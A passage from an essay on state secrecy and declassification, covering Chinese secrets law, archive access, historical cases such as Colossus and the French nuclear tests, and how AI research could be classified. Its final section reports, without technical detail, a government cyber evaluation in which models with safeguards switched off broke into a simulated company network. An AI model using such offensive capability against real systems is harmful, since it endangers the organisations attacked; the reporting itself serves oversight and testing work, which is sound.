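This helps explain why Chinese courts defer to officials on secrecy. Courts cannot question an agency's decision that information is secret, according to a 2007 report by the organisation Human Rights in China, cited by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China in *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010). The commission, which monitors human rights and the rule of law in China, added that courts hardly assess the actual harm in national security cases. Leaving technical judgments to specialists is defensible, and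 British and French judges are also cautious about second-guessing officials. But in most British leak cases, prosecutors have to persuade a jury that the disclosure was damaging. In China, the body that supervises classification decides the most important question, whether the information is secret, before the judge reaches a verdict.

### Xue Feng and the oil wells

The case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, shows what this can mean for someone who believes information is public. Xue was born in Xi'an, earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago and joined IHS, an American energy consultancy, in 2001. Four years later he helped it buy a database with the locations and reserves of 32,115 Chinese oil wells and prospecting sites. Most of them belonged to PetroChina, a listed company controlled by a state-owned one.

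Xue and IHS both believed the database was an ordinary commercial product, according to the Dui Hua Foundation's *Beijing court upholds verdict against American geologist on state secrets charge* (2011). A Chinese company had prepared it, and sellers had advertised it online for several years. Officials classified the information only after IHS bought it. State security agents detained Xue during a business trip in November 2007 and held him for weeks before telling the American embassy. He waited more than a year to see a lawyer, and he told consular officials that his interrogators had burned him with cigarettes.

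In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue to eight years in prison and fined him 200,000 yuan, then about $30,000. The court found that he had "endangered our country's national security" but gave few details of the damage, the Associated Press (2010) reported. It ruled that the data were secret because the government had declared them so, even though they had been openly on sale, according to the AP's *American geologist appeals his 8 year prison term in China*. Xue appealed and lost in February 2011. Fox News' *China court rejects appeal by jailed US geologist* reports that his lawyer, Tong Wei, complained that the judges had deferred to the government's authority without considering the late classification. That account comes from the defence, but it fits what outside lawyers and researchers had already observed about Chinese secrecy trials.

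Nobody had classified the database when Xue obtained it, so his case differs from that of someone who buys a stolen classified file. That buyer might also be in legal trouble in Britain or France, since a government can reasonably argue that advertising a secret doesn't make it public. Joshua Rosenzweig of Dui Hua, an American group that campaigns for prisoners in China, told the Financial Times that people can't always know beforehand that a transaction is wrong (quoted in China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*). IHS continued to do business in China and was still selling the data in 2011.

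The case also shows how easily commercial information can become a state secret. In 2010 the agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies required them to protect business and technical information that fell within the scope of state secrets. The Congressional-Executive Commission noted that some of these companies may have had the power to classify it themselves. If a company can own a database, profit from controlling it and also classify it, a foreign buyer can hardly tell a trade dispute from a national security case.

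The current rules would give Xue better arguments. Since March 2014, officials have had to classify a secret at the time it arises. The 2025 rules also forbid them to classify anything that is already lawfully public or whose spread they can no longer control. A database on sale for years seems to meet at least the second description. But the rule on combined data would help the prosecution. Although one well's coordinates might be harmless, officials could argue that 32,115 sets together had reached the scale at which they become secret. The secrecy administration would still decide which argument was right.

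Late classification matters for AI because researchers build on each other's published work. If a Chinese laboratory openly sold a training data set and officials later classified it, the buyers couldn't undo their purchase or remove what their models had learned from it. The newer rules make such a decision harder to justify, but a buyer facing trial would have to rely on the secrecy administration to enforce those rules.

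### The 25-year rule for archives

Until 2021, archives in China generally opened after 30 years. The NPC Standing Committee's *Archives Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2020)* cut this to 25 years. Records on subjects such as the economy, education, science and culture can open sooner. Records that affect national security or major national interests, or that are otherwise unsuitable for opening, can stay closed longer.

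The last of these exceptions is very broad, because a Chinese archive only has to judge that a record is unsuitable for opening. The record doesn't have to be a state secret, and the extra delay has no maximum. The 2021 French law also left some closures without an end date, but it tied them to particular subjects, such as the design of weapons still in use.

The two Chinese timetables don't quite match. If the AI report were highly secret, its classification would expire in 2046, five years before the general opening date of 2051. If it were top secret, it could stay classified until 2056. The ministry might also open the report early as a scientific record or keep it closed as a security risk, so the release date would depend partly on which description officials chose.

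The body that classified a record must review it, even if it sent the record to an archive decades ago. If that body no longer exists, its successor does the review. The 2025 rules require organisations to review secret files before transferring them, which should reduce the number that arrive still classified. For files already in the archives, the rules leave the secrecy and archive administrations to write the procedure later.

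The two administrations had issued provisional rules on this in 1991. A Chinese article on them, *《各级国家档案馆馆藏档案解密和划分控制使用范围的暂行规定》的内容、意义及修订建议*, describes them as an important basis for declassifying and opening records, but finds their definitions and responsibilities unclear and gaps in their procedures. The rules also cover "controlled use", which lets archivists restrict a record separately from its classification. A document can therefore be declassified and held in a public archive but still be unavailable to most readers.

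### The Foreign Ministry archive

China's Foreign Ministry opened its historical files to the public in January 2004. The first batch had about 10,000 items, mostly from 1949 to 1955, and included telegrams on relations with the Soviet Union and speeches drafted by Zhou Enlai, then premier and foreign minister, according to the announcement in Business Recorder. Two years later the ministry released almost 26,000 more from 1956 to 1960, according to VOA's *China Releases Old Diplomatic Files*. In 2008 it declassified up to 70% of the original documents for a third batch, according to China Daily (2008). That batch covered talks with the United States about journalists, Taiwan and the Vietnam War.

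In *An Introduction to the PRC's Foreign Affairs Ministry Declassification of Diplomatic Documents*, Wu and Shen considered the files very valuable for research on China's relations with South-East Asia, and regretted that scholars writing in Chinese and English rarely cited them. Many scholars had assumed that the ministry had released little of importance. The release also came late, since under the old 30-year rule, papers from 1965 would have been due for release in 1995.

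By 2012 readers could see some 80,000 documents in the Foreign Ministry's archive. The ministry then closed the archive, and when it reopened in 2013, about 8,000 were still available. In *China's Foreign Ministry curtails access to declassified historic archives*, Boehler quotes a historian who called the remaining documents "basically useless" and who spoke anonymously for fear of losing further access. A British historian told Boehler that even the relatively liberal Shanghai city archive had tightened its rules, and that the change of national leadership was a likely reason. The ministry's archive closed again in 2014 and reopened in December 2016.

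Kazushi Minami, a historian who visited the Foreign Ministry archive in 2017, described the visit in the Wilson Center's *China's Foreign Ministry Archive*. He needed a stamped letter from a Chinese institution and had to list the countries and years he was studying. Apart from one Chinese person who seemed to be an insider, he was the only reader. When he searched for words outside his stated topic, an archivist came over to ask whether the topic had changed. He found 600 items for the Soviet Union, 74 for the United States, 36 for Japan and 24 for Taiwan. These numbers were slightly lower than those another scholar had found in 2013, and nearly everything came from two uncontroversial departments, one of which handled protocol.

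No one outside the government knows exactly why the ministry withdrew the files. Minami describes them as reclassified, but it isn't clear whether officials formally made them secret again or just took them off the computers. Ordinary secrecy terms can't easily explain the withdrawal. The newest papers dated from 1965, so even a 30-year term would have ended in 1995 unless someone had extended it, and the public had been reading them for years. Today's rules against classifying information that is already lawfully public came after the withdrawal, and they don't stop an archive from restricting an unclassified document.

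The Chinese ministry removed about nine-tenths of its open documents without publishing a decision that anyone could challenge, whereas Britain re-closes records through a panel and France has done so by law. The ministry didn't restore the documents when it reopened the archive in 2016, and CLIR's *The Chinese Archive* (2023) still described it as admitting only approved individuals. A historian who had cited one of the missing telegrams in 2010 could no longer check the quotation, and neither could anyone who doubted it.

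## What happened when technical secrets were released

Under the old 30-year rule, a British report from 1945 would normally have opened in about 1976, but the main technical report on Colossus, the computer that British codebreakers used against the German High Command, opened in 2000. Archive deadlines explain little about when technical secrets came out in the five cases below. Rival researchers, lawsuits and politicians usually mattered more. In one case, the government withdrew tens of thousands of files that the public could already read.

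### Colossus

Staff at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, used Colossus to attack a German teleprinter cipher they called Tunny. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, took the first machine there by truck in January 1944, according to the news site The Record. In 1945 three of the codebreakers, Jack Good, Donald Michie and Geoffrey Timms, wrote *The general report on Tunny*, a full account of how they had broken the cipher and what Colossus did.

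The government then had most of the machines dismantled, though GCHQ kept two until about 1960. Flowers burned his design drawings on official orders. Nobody who had worked on Colossus could talk about it, so when American engineers unveiled a large electronic computer called ENIAC in 1946, most people thought it was the first.

The secret of Colossus began to come out in the 1970s, mainly because the computer scientist Brian Randell kept asking about it. He taped interviews with Flowers, Michie, Good and others, and spent years negotiating with the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's file on releasing information about early wartime computers, held at The National Archives as *Colossus computer*, runs from 1970 to 1976. According to Computer Weekly's *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*, officials cleared Randell's paper just in time for a 1976 conference at Los Alamos,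 but asked him not to imply that the machine was built for codebreaking. A BBC television series revealed the machine's purpose a year later.

Randell also urged the prime minister to have a report on Colossus written while the people involved were still alive, even if it had to stay classified indefinitely. This was a good idea because it would have recorded what the engineers remembered before they died, with little risk to secrecy, and the report could still have been released decades later.

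In 1995 the US National Security Agency released about 5,000 wartime documents under American freedom of information law. They included reports by American servicemen who had worked at Bletchley Park, so Britain had less to protect. In 2000 GCHQ released the British "General Report on Tunny", which The Independent described as a 500-page history. Tony Sale, who was leading a project to rebuild Colossus, explained in *Part of the "General Report on Tunny", the Newmanry History* (Sale, 2001) that he had started with the section on Colossus because his team needed it to finish the rebuild. They needed a 55-year-old technical report because the government had destroyed most of the other evidence.

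The Record reported in 2024, when GCHQ published new photographs of Colossus, that much of the National Archives' material on the machine was still classified.

The harm done by the delay is harder to assess. The builders lost decades of recognition, and historians of computing worked from a false account. But secrecy didn't keep all the knowledge out of British industry and universities. Max Newman, who had run the Colossus section, moved to Manchester, where engineers ran one of the first modern computers in 1948. In the early years secrecy probably protected Britain's ability to read messages from similar cipher machines used by other countries. That reason for secrecy must have been very weak by the 1990s.

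### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer, helped edit the Tunny report when it appeared as a book, *Breaking Teleprinter Ciphers at Bletchley Park* (Good, Michie and Timms, 2015). GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography, the work he is best known for, before he did, and had kept this secret for more than 20 years.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, for example by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient makes two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key will unlock it. In the best-known version, the published key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but an eavesdropper who has only the product would take far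 too long to find them.

James Ellis of GCHQ argued in 1970 that such a system was possible, without knowing how to build one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and kept it secret. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States, along with a method that matched Williamson's. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced RSA, which was essentially the same as Cocks's method.

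GCHQ therefore had Cocks's method to itself for about four years, but it didn't admit to the work until December 1997. It then began publishing six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. One was by Ellis, who had died a few weeks earlier. Matt Blaze, an American cryptographer, wrote on a mailing list that it was the most interesting paper he had seen in a while (*secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Blaze, 1997).

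Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an internal history that Schneier discusses in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, includes a defence of secrecy. It argues that most scientists try to publish first because their work becomes valuable when others read it, whereas cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know as little as possible. This explains the first few years of silence well enough, but not the next 20, when any adversary could read about RSA in a library. No archive deadline required GCHQ to release the papers in 1997, since the oldest was only 27 years old and intelligence records could stay closed for much longer.

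The delay did the public little harm, but only because outsiders had the same idea so soon. It harmed the inventors much more. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque, notes that by 1997 public recognition had already gone to the people who rediscovered the inventors' work. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

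Secrecy may also have made the work worse. A few people at GCHQ had the main idea years before anyone else, but outsiders were the first to find its most important uses. Schneier, a security expert, points out that GCHQ didn't see its discovery as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, and didn't think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He thinks these problems were obvious to anyone trying to protect business and personal messages but didn't occur to people protecting a military. In December 1977 Ellis was still writing that many people worried that impostors might make the method unusable. That note became public through an American freedom of information request, with its references blacked out, according to a post on Cryptography Stack Exchange.

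### The nuclear files Britain took back

In July 2018 the Ministry of Defence asked The National Archives to suspend access to the whole ES series, the records of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The archives received a request in November to suspend access to the AB series, on atomic energy, according to The National Archives' *Records of the AB and ES series placed access under review*. People who looked for the files online found only a notice that they were closed during a review of access. The files ranged from the private papers of John Cockcroft, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, to reports on bomb tests in Australia and the Pacific (South China Morning Post's *Access denied British nuclear archive files mysteriously withdrawn*).

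According to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Deidre Brock MP raises questions on Britain’s nuclear weapons archive files*, a minister described the exercise as a security review. A later statement, UK Parliament's *Nuclear Test Veterans* (2024), gave the reason as "emerging national security considerations" and put the number of files at about 74,000. The government hasn't explained what those considerations were.

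The ministry planned its review in five stages. It started with two groups of files that it thought unlikely to matter, then sorted the rest by original classification and by date. These stages cleared about 38,000 files by July 2021, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records update* (2021). A check of file titles cleared another 29,000 that year. The last stage, an in-depth review of about 9,000 records, has been much slower. By October 2025 the ministry had released just over 5,200 of them, bringing the total returned to over 70,000 (Ministry of Defence, *Review of nuclear archive records*, 2025). Almost 4,000 files were still unavailable after seven years, and in November 2026 the ministry still described the review as ongoing.

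About 95% of the files have therefore gone back. This suggests that the ministry could have left most of them open while it looked for the dangerous ones, especially as it cleared 67,000 without an in-depth review. In its defence, old bomb designs remain dangerous, and officials who suspected a serious leak couldn't safely tell readers where to look. But many of these files had been open for years, so anyone who wanted to copy the most sensitive pages had already had plenty of time.

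The National Archives' *List of Closed ES Records at TNA* (2024) shows the effect on one part of the collection, ES 1. The archive listed 648 ES 1 records in 2018, all of which had been open except three extracts containing personal information. By May 2024 the ministry had cleared 421 of them and was still reviewing the other 227, including squadron reports on flights during Grapple Z, a series of British bomb tests in 1958. It had retained another 1,003 ES 1 records instead of transferring them.

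The ministry, not the archive's re-closure panel, carried out this review. Requests for the files could also become harder to pursue, because since 2021 the ministry has assessed freedom of information requests for files under review against a rule that lets public bodies refuse overly burdensome ones.

A department can also borrow back a file without giving a reason. In January and May 2025 the National Archives withdrew seven defence files at the ministry's request. All were about radiation safety during British bomb tests, and none had been covered by the 2018 review. The archive's *Access status of ES/DEFE files* says the Public Records Act lets departments recall their own records for official business, and that the ministry gave no reason.

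The people most interested in such files are often the servicemen who took part in the tests, and their families. Many believe that fallout harmed their health. The ministry denies that the 2018 review is related to their concerns and says it has given priority to files that may relate to testing. But the withdrawal came while veterans were looking for evidence, and other records show why they were suspicious.

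Government lawyers gathered over 28,000 records on Britain's nuclear tests in a database called Merlin, to deal with compensation claims by almost 1,000 veterans. The database stayed at the Atomic Weapons Establishment until the journalist Susie Boniface found that it contained information about medical monitoring. The government published 151 of the records in 2024 and began a wider release in 2025. By April 2026, over 19,300 were open at the National Archives (Parallel Parliament's *Veterans* (2026)).

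Another document was leaked. In 2014 government scientists reviewed radiation readings from Christmas Island in the Pacific and found that they rose to as much as seven times the normal background level after explosions. They also found that a 1993 report, on which the government had based its denials of fallout there, was incomplete and partly wrong. Their review stayed secret until March 2026, according to Hogg in *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests*, and many of the test veterans had died by then. Hogg and his co-authors think the readings are high enough to support war pension claims, but accept that it would be hard to prove that fallout caused particular illnesses.

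On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an independent panel on the effects of Britain's nuclear tests on veterans and their families (Prime Minister's Office, *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long*, 2026). The panel aims to publish an interim report by the 75th anniversary of the first British test, in October 2027.

### The French tests in Polynesia

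France tested nuclear weapons in French Polynesia from 1966 to 1996, and it too faced pressure from people who believed the tests had made them ill. Two associations of test victims asked for secret documents in 2004. In 2010 a Paris court told the defence minister to consult the secrecy commission before deciding, and the Conseil d'État upheld the ruling in 2012. In two opinions, the commission then recommended releasing 2,118 of the 2,168 pages it had considered, according to testimony at a parliamentary hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2025).

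In 2013 the government declassified 233 documents in four batches. ICAN France, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objected in *Essais nucléaires mettre fin à la double peine frappant les archives* that these were a small part of the archives and that several contained blank pages. In March 2021 the investigative organisation Disclose used the declassified documents to recalculate how much radiation had reached the islands, and concluded that the state had underestimated it.

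The government changed its approach that summer. At a meeting in Paris in July, Polynesian representatives made access to the archives a priority, and officials agreed to open everything except the information about nuclear weapons that French law keeps permanently closed. The Ministère des Armées' *Point d'avancement sur l'ouverture des archives des essais nucléaires en Polynésie française* (2022) attributes the decision to President Macron. A commission that included two Polynesian representatives began work in October.

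Archivists and nuclear experts at the defence archives went through 840 boxes one document at a time. By January 2025 they had opened 398, which hold about 98,000 documents. Readers could see the other 442 only with an exemption, because other closure periods still applied. The reviewers permanently withheld 194 documents, which they took out of their boxes so that people could read the rest. They still had 33 boxes to check. The archives did this in less than three years with no extra staff or money.

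The most convincing check came from Yvette Tommasini, a school inspector who represented Polynesia on the commission. She accepted a security clearance and could read any document she asked for at the defence archives, including those that will never open to the public. The other Polynesian representative declined clearance because the form was too intrusive. Tommasini couldn't check everything, but she could see whether documents described as dangerous really were. Britain has offered the public no similar check on the files it withdrew in 2018.

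The July 2021 archive law helped with the older papers. For newer ones that were still classified, results depended heavily on which archive held them. By the end of 2024, the defence archives had got 94% of the classified documents researchers requested declassified. The national archives had asked for 44 documents to be declassified. Ministries had approved two and refused 19, and most of the others were still awaiting a decision.

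Another gap is the archive of the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the public body that designed the bombs. The law lets the CEA keep its own records, so it has never sent any to the national archives, and researchers have to apply to the CEA itself. Several researchers told the inquiry that most of its archives were closed, according to the record of another hearing at the Assemblée nationale. In Polynesia, the governors' papers were inaccessible because a court had ruled that Polynesian officials couldn't manage access to records belonging to the French state.

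Some evidence may be gone. Mereana Reid Arbelot, who led the inquiry's work, asked about a doctor's report from the ship *La Coquille*, which visited the Gambier islands just after a test in July 1966. An official found what she thought was the report in a 2005 magazine, but Reid Arbelot doubted that it was what researchers wanted. Reid Arbelot also asked about a notebook in which a head teacher on the islands had recorded her pupils' symptoms. Soldiers had reportedly confiscated it, and nobody at the hearing knew where it was.

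The inquiry heard 123 people and presented its conclusions in June 2025. According to a Sénat summary, the inquiry wanted France to accept responsibility for the tests instead of treating compensation as an act of solidarity. The summary also says that €108 million was paid between 2010 and 2025, for 1,538 successful claims. ICAN France says many victims have had difficulty claiming under the 2010 compensation law because they lack evidence of exposure. Whether someone was paid under the state's own scheme could depend on papers the state kept secret.

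Secrecy also made people less willing to believe the state when it did publish something. Meltz (2022), a historian who took part in the July 2021 meeting, argues in *Tristes secrets* that secrecy and lies about the tests' effects have steadily fed suspicion and resentment in Polynesia. The opened archives haven't yet reached many people. The ministry's web page on the test archives had 1,340 visits in 2024, about half as many as the year before.

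### Project 523

China's Project 523 was a secret military programme to find new malaria drugs. It took its name from 23 May 1967, when officials met in Beijing to launch it. North Vietnam had asked for help because drug-resistant malaria was disabling its soldiers. More than 500 researchers from dozens of institutions eventually took part.

In 1971 a group led by Tu Youyou in Beijing found that an extract of sweet wormwood, a plant used in traditional Chinese medicine, cleared malaria parasites from infected mice. The group tested the extract on patients the following year and isolated the active substance, now called artemisinin. Teams in Yunnan and Shandong soon isolated it too.

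A Chinese journal published the chemical structure in 1977. Two years later, the *Chinese Medical Journal* reported in English on about 2,000 patients. Both papers listed a research group as the author rather than individuals. Participants later recalled that officials allowed the first paper partly because they had heard that chemists in Yugoslavia were studying a similar substance from the same plant and might publish first. The Vietnam War had also ended by then, so there was less reason to keep the medicine secret.

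About six years passed between discovery and publication. That is short compared with Colossus, but malaria was killing large numbers of people every year. The World Health Organization didn't recommend artemisinin combinations for drug-resistant malaria until 2001, more than 20 years after the results were published, so secrecy probably wasn't the main reason patients outside China waited so long for the drug.

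Deciding who deserved the credit took longer still. In 2006 Zhang Jianfang, who had helped run the programme, published a history whose Chinese title means "A Belated Report". The following year two malaria researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, Louis Miller and Xinzhuan Su, asked scientists at a meeting in Shanghai who had discovered artemisinin, and nobody could tell them. After investigating, they concluded in 2011 that Tu deserved most of the credit. She won a Lasker Award, a major American medical prize, that year and a share of the Nobel Prize in 2015. Some former participants thought this undervalued the other teams. Because papers had been anonymous and meetings secret, such a dispute was almost inevitable, and it would have been easier to settle in 1977.

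### What brought the secrets out

| Secret | When the work took place | When it came out | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 1943–45 | Partly in the 1970s, technical report in 2000 | Researchers' persistence, American releases and loss of military value |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | 1970–74 | 1997 | Discovery by outsiders 20 years earlier |
| British nuclear files | Mostly the early decades of the nuclear programme | Over many years, until the 2018 withdrawal | Routine transfer to the archive |
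| French nuclear tests | 1966–96 | 2013, then from 2021 | Lawsuits, then political pressure |
| Artemisinin | 1967–77 | 1977 | Fear of losing priority, and less military need |

The British nuclear files are the only ones here that came out mainly through the ordinary archive rules, and they are also the ones the government took back. A legal deadline can open many records without anyone campaigning for them, but it doesn't stop officials from withdrawing them later.

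The possibility that outsiders would publish first seems to have pushed Chinese officials to publish, because they wanted China to get the credit. GCHQ, by contrast, stayed silent for two decades after outsiders' discoveries had ended its lead. There is little reason to keep a secret that rivals already know, but an agency that doesn't need credit also has little reason to release it.

Political pressure worked best when secrecy had identifiable victims. The French and British test veterans could go to court, talk to journalists and embarrass ministers, but nobody could organise a comparable campaign about an encryption method they had never heard of. A technical secret that harms people only by slowing research could therefore last much longer than one about tests that may have made them ill.

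Five famous cases can't show how long technical secrets usually last. They are famous because the secrets came out, so they probably make release look more likely than it is. They may also make secrecy look less useful than it is, since a secret that still prevents attacks wouldn't be among them. Nobody outside government can count the secrets that are still kept. Schneier pointed out that even after GCHQ's disclosure, the public didn't know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography before hearing about it from others.

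## How AI work could become an official secret

Colossus, the nuclear tests and Project 523 all began as government work, so officials controlled the results from the start. Private companies now do most of the leading AI research, and a government that wants to keep some of it secret first needs legal authority over it. Britain and France mostly gain that authority when a developer signs a contract or applies for a patent. China goes further by requiring developers to report work that ought to be secret.

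| Route | What it reaches | Does the developer have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract (all three countries) | Work done under the contract, and secrets the state shares for it | Yes, by taking the contract |
| Notification under Britain's 1989 Act | People whose work is connected with the intelligence services | No |
| Patent secrecy in Britain and France | Inventions described in patent applications | No, but it affects only people who apply |
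| French restricted laboratory | Access to the laboratory, not its results | Companies normally volunteer, but individual researchers have no say |
| China's science and technology secrets | Research by any organisation or individual | No |

### Contracts and notices in Britain

If a private AI company in London used its own model and money to find the same way of breaking into power stations that the ministry found in the earlier example, British officials couldn't simply mark the company's report SECRET. The Cabinet Office's markings apply to government information, including what contractors produce for the government, and no general law lets a minister classify a private company's own discovery. Nuclear plants are an exception, because the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence for anyone to recklessly disclose information that might prejudice the security of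 a nuclear site.

The company's position changes if the Ministry of Defence pays for the test under a contract. The ministry sends the company a "security aspects letter" listing which parts of the work are classified and at what level, and the staff who do the work become government contractors under the 1989 Act. Having agreed to this, the company can't later change its mind about keeping the results secret. It can probably still sell the underlying model to the public, because the contract covers only the test. The same goes for a university team that takes on a classified contract.

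A notice under the 1989 Act can extend the strict rule for intelligence officers to other people without anyone's consent. An engineer who helped GCHQ adapt a model could receive a notice, but an engineer who had built the same model and never dealt with the agencies couldn't.

### Secret patents

Patent applications give officials a regular chance to inspect private inventions. Britain's Intellectual Property Office screens every application, according to its *National security checks on patent applications*. The office advises inventors who suspect their application is sensitive not to file it electronically. They can deliver it by hand to Newport instead.

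Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the patent office can impose a secrecy order that forbids an applicant to publish the invention or tell anyone about it. According to IPcopy's *Patent box and UK secrecy orders* (2014), by a former Ministry of Defence patent specialist, the application can proceed until it is ready to be granted, but the office doesn't publish it. A minister must reconsider the order within nine months of the filing date and at least once every 12 months after that, a stricter timetable than for any British file marked SECRET. These orders are rare. CIPA (2022), the professional body for patent attorneys, put the number at around 100 applications a year and told its members that most attorneys would never deal with one.

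The Defence Secretary gives the Patent Office a list of sensitive technologies. According to the UK Patent Office's *Technology which may be subject to section 22 of the Patents Act*, an invention on the list doesn't automatically become secret, and the minister can add new categories. Officials redacted the public version on national security grounds, and the Information Commissioner upheld their decision, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Technology prejudicial to national security or public safety*. The public list therefore doesn't show everything that could make an AI invention secret.

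Under France's Intellectual Property Code, by contrast, patent applicants can't freely disclose or use an invention until they have permission, which they get automatically after five months if the state does nothing. Before then, the defence minister can require a renewable one-year extension of the ban, and the applicant can claim compensation for any loss. The ban lapses if the minister doesn't renew it, whereas a British order stays in force until someone revokes it.

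Patent secrecy probably covers little of the most important AI work. Inventors must explain an invention publicly to get a patent, so an AI company can protect a training method more easily by telling nobody. Model weights aren't something people patent. No official screens a paper before a British or French researcher posts it online, unless the researcher has already accepted secrecy duties.

### Restricted laboratories in France

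Under IGI 1300, the French instruction on defence secrecy, a company needs a security clearance before it can hold defence secrets for a contract, and so do the staff who will see them. Companies can choose whether to sign such a contract, as in Britain. But under article 413-9 of the Penal Code, information is a defence secret if it concerns national defence and officials have classified it, even if the state didn't produce it. A minister could in principle try to classify what a private company had found. This seems unworkable without the company's cooperation, since officials would need to know what the company had and who had seen it.

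France also protects some research that isn't classified. Under a scheme to protect the nation's scientific and technical potential (PPST), which took its current form in 2011, ministers can designate a restricted area, or *zone à régime restrictif*, in a public or private laboratory. They do this where foreign powers, terrorists or weapons programmes could exploit the laboratory's knowledge. Anyone who wants to work there, including a doctoral student, needs permission from the head of the institution, who must first get the ministry's opinion. People who enter without permission face up to six months in prison and a €7,500 fine.

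These rules control access to the laboratory more than the release of information from it. Researchers in a restricted area can normally still publish, and their notes don't become defence secrets. A foreign student might therefore fail to get approval to work on an AI project whose main results appear at an open conference. This can make sense because a paper leaves out much of what people learn by working in the laboratory. The restriction is also easier to reverse than classification, because the minister can end the designation without anyone having to declassify anything.

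### China's duty to submit research

If the London company were in Shanghai, it might have to submit its own discovery for classification. China's *科学技术保密规定* (2015), rules from the science ministry and the secrecy administration, requires any organisation or individual whose research ought to be a state secret to protect it first and then submit it for classification. An organisation without the power to classify sends the work to a superior body that has it, or to the ministry responsible for its field, or failing that to the provincial science department. An inventor working alone submits the work to the provincial department, but only after tests have shown that the result is mature and reliable.

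Research qualifies if leaking it could have any one of four effects:

- weakening national defence or public security
- reducing the international competitiveness of Chinese science and technology
- holding back long-term economic and social development
- damaging the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations

The test of competitiveness makes these rules far broader than anything in Britain or France. A cheaper way to train a language model may have no connection with defence, but under the rules' wording it could be a state secret because a rival could use it to catch up. The rules also list what officials should protect within a project, including its technical route and its key "know-how, parameters and processes". In 2015 the drafters presumably took "parameters" to mean things like manufacturing settings, but Chinese engineers use the same word, *canshu*, for the parameters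 of an AI model.

The 2015 rules exempt research that is already public or that officials can't effectively contain. Under the secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules, officials should classify as little as possible, and the State Council's 2024 regulations forbid them to classify anything that the law requires them to publish. An official who followed all these rules closely would leave most AI research unclassified. But officials also have to judge whether a new method gives China an edge over its rivals, and a cautious official would lean towards deciding that it does.

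Once a project is secret, the staff must clear papers, patent applications and conference talks in advance, and the project shouldn't normally employ foreigners. The developer can't sell the results, even within China, without approval from the body that classified them. Results classified at the two lower levels can receive a "secret patent" if that body agrees, but top secret work can't be patented. Companies that build secret computer systems or develop weapons also need a secrecy qualification from the government before they start. Purely military research has its own rules.

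To protect researchers' careers, China's science ministry bars employers from denying them prizes or promotion because their results can't be published, and requires employers to assess their unpublished papers fairly. Project 523's scientists could have benefited from such protection. But researchers elsewhere still can't read the secret work, check it or build on it.

Some Chinese research is restricted without being a state secret. The science ministry's standard for marking research reports has a "restricted" level below the three secret ones, for reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules describe "internal matters", which aren't state secrets but are unsuitable to publish for a certain time. A university could declassify an AI report and then move it into one of these categories.

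### Export controls and business secrets

Export controls restrict where technology can be sent but do not make it secret. A company that needs a licence to send a model abroad can usually sell it at home, and its engineers can discuss it with colleagues who have no security clearance. British rules and the European Union rules that apply in France generally exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public.

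Commercial confidentiality is simpler, because a company chooses to keep its weights private and can publish them whenever it likes. But no archive law will ever force it to, because the British and French deadlines for opening records apply only to public records. If the company fails, its weights and test logs may disappear.

All of these restrictions can apply to the same model at once. In the example, the company might treat the weights as a business secret and need a licence to export them, while the ministry keeps the results of the power station test classified. Declassifying the results in 2031 would remove only the ministry's restriction. If the company then refused to explain how it had run the test, declassification would make little difference to a journalist.

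### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, is part of Britain's science department, so its civil servants have the ordinary duties of Crown servants under the 1989 Act. It depends on companies for access to unreleased models and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A company could decline to take part if it feared the government would classify its results, which gives AISI a practical reason to avoid excessive secrecy.

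AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), written under the institute's earlier name, sets out a policy of publishing "a select portion" of results. The institute withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. These reasons for secrecy should lapse at different times. A test question needs protection only until the institute stops using it, while a weakness in a real network should stay secret until someone repairs it. But a reader who notices a gap in a report may not be able to tell which reason applied.

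In December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the public versions would perform. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, when building its recent test networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

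An intelligence agency helped design a test of a dangerous capability, and the government published the result within months of the models' arrival. Publishing it looks like the right decision, because companies can't prepare for an attack they haven't heard of, and secrecy wouldn't have made the models any weaker. But Zero Energy is an invented network. The power station test in the example would have revealed how to attack real equipment, so officials would have a much better case for classifying the details.

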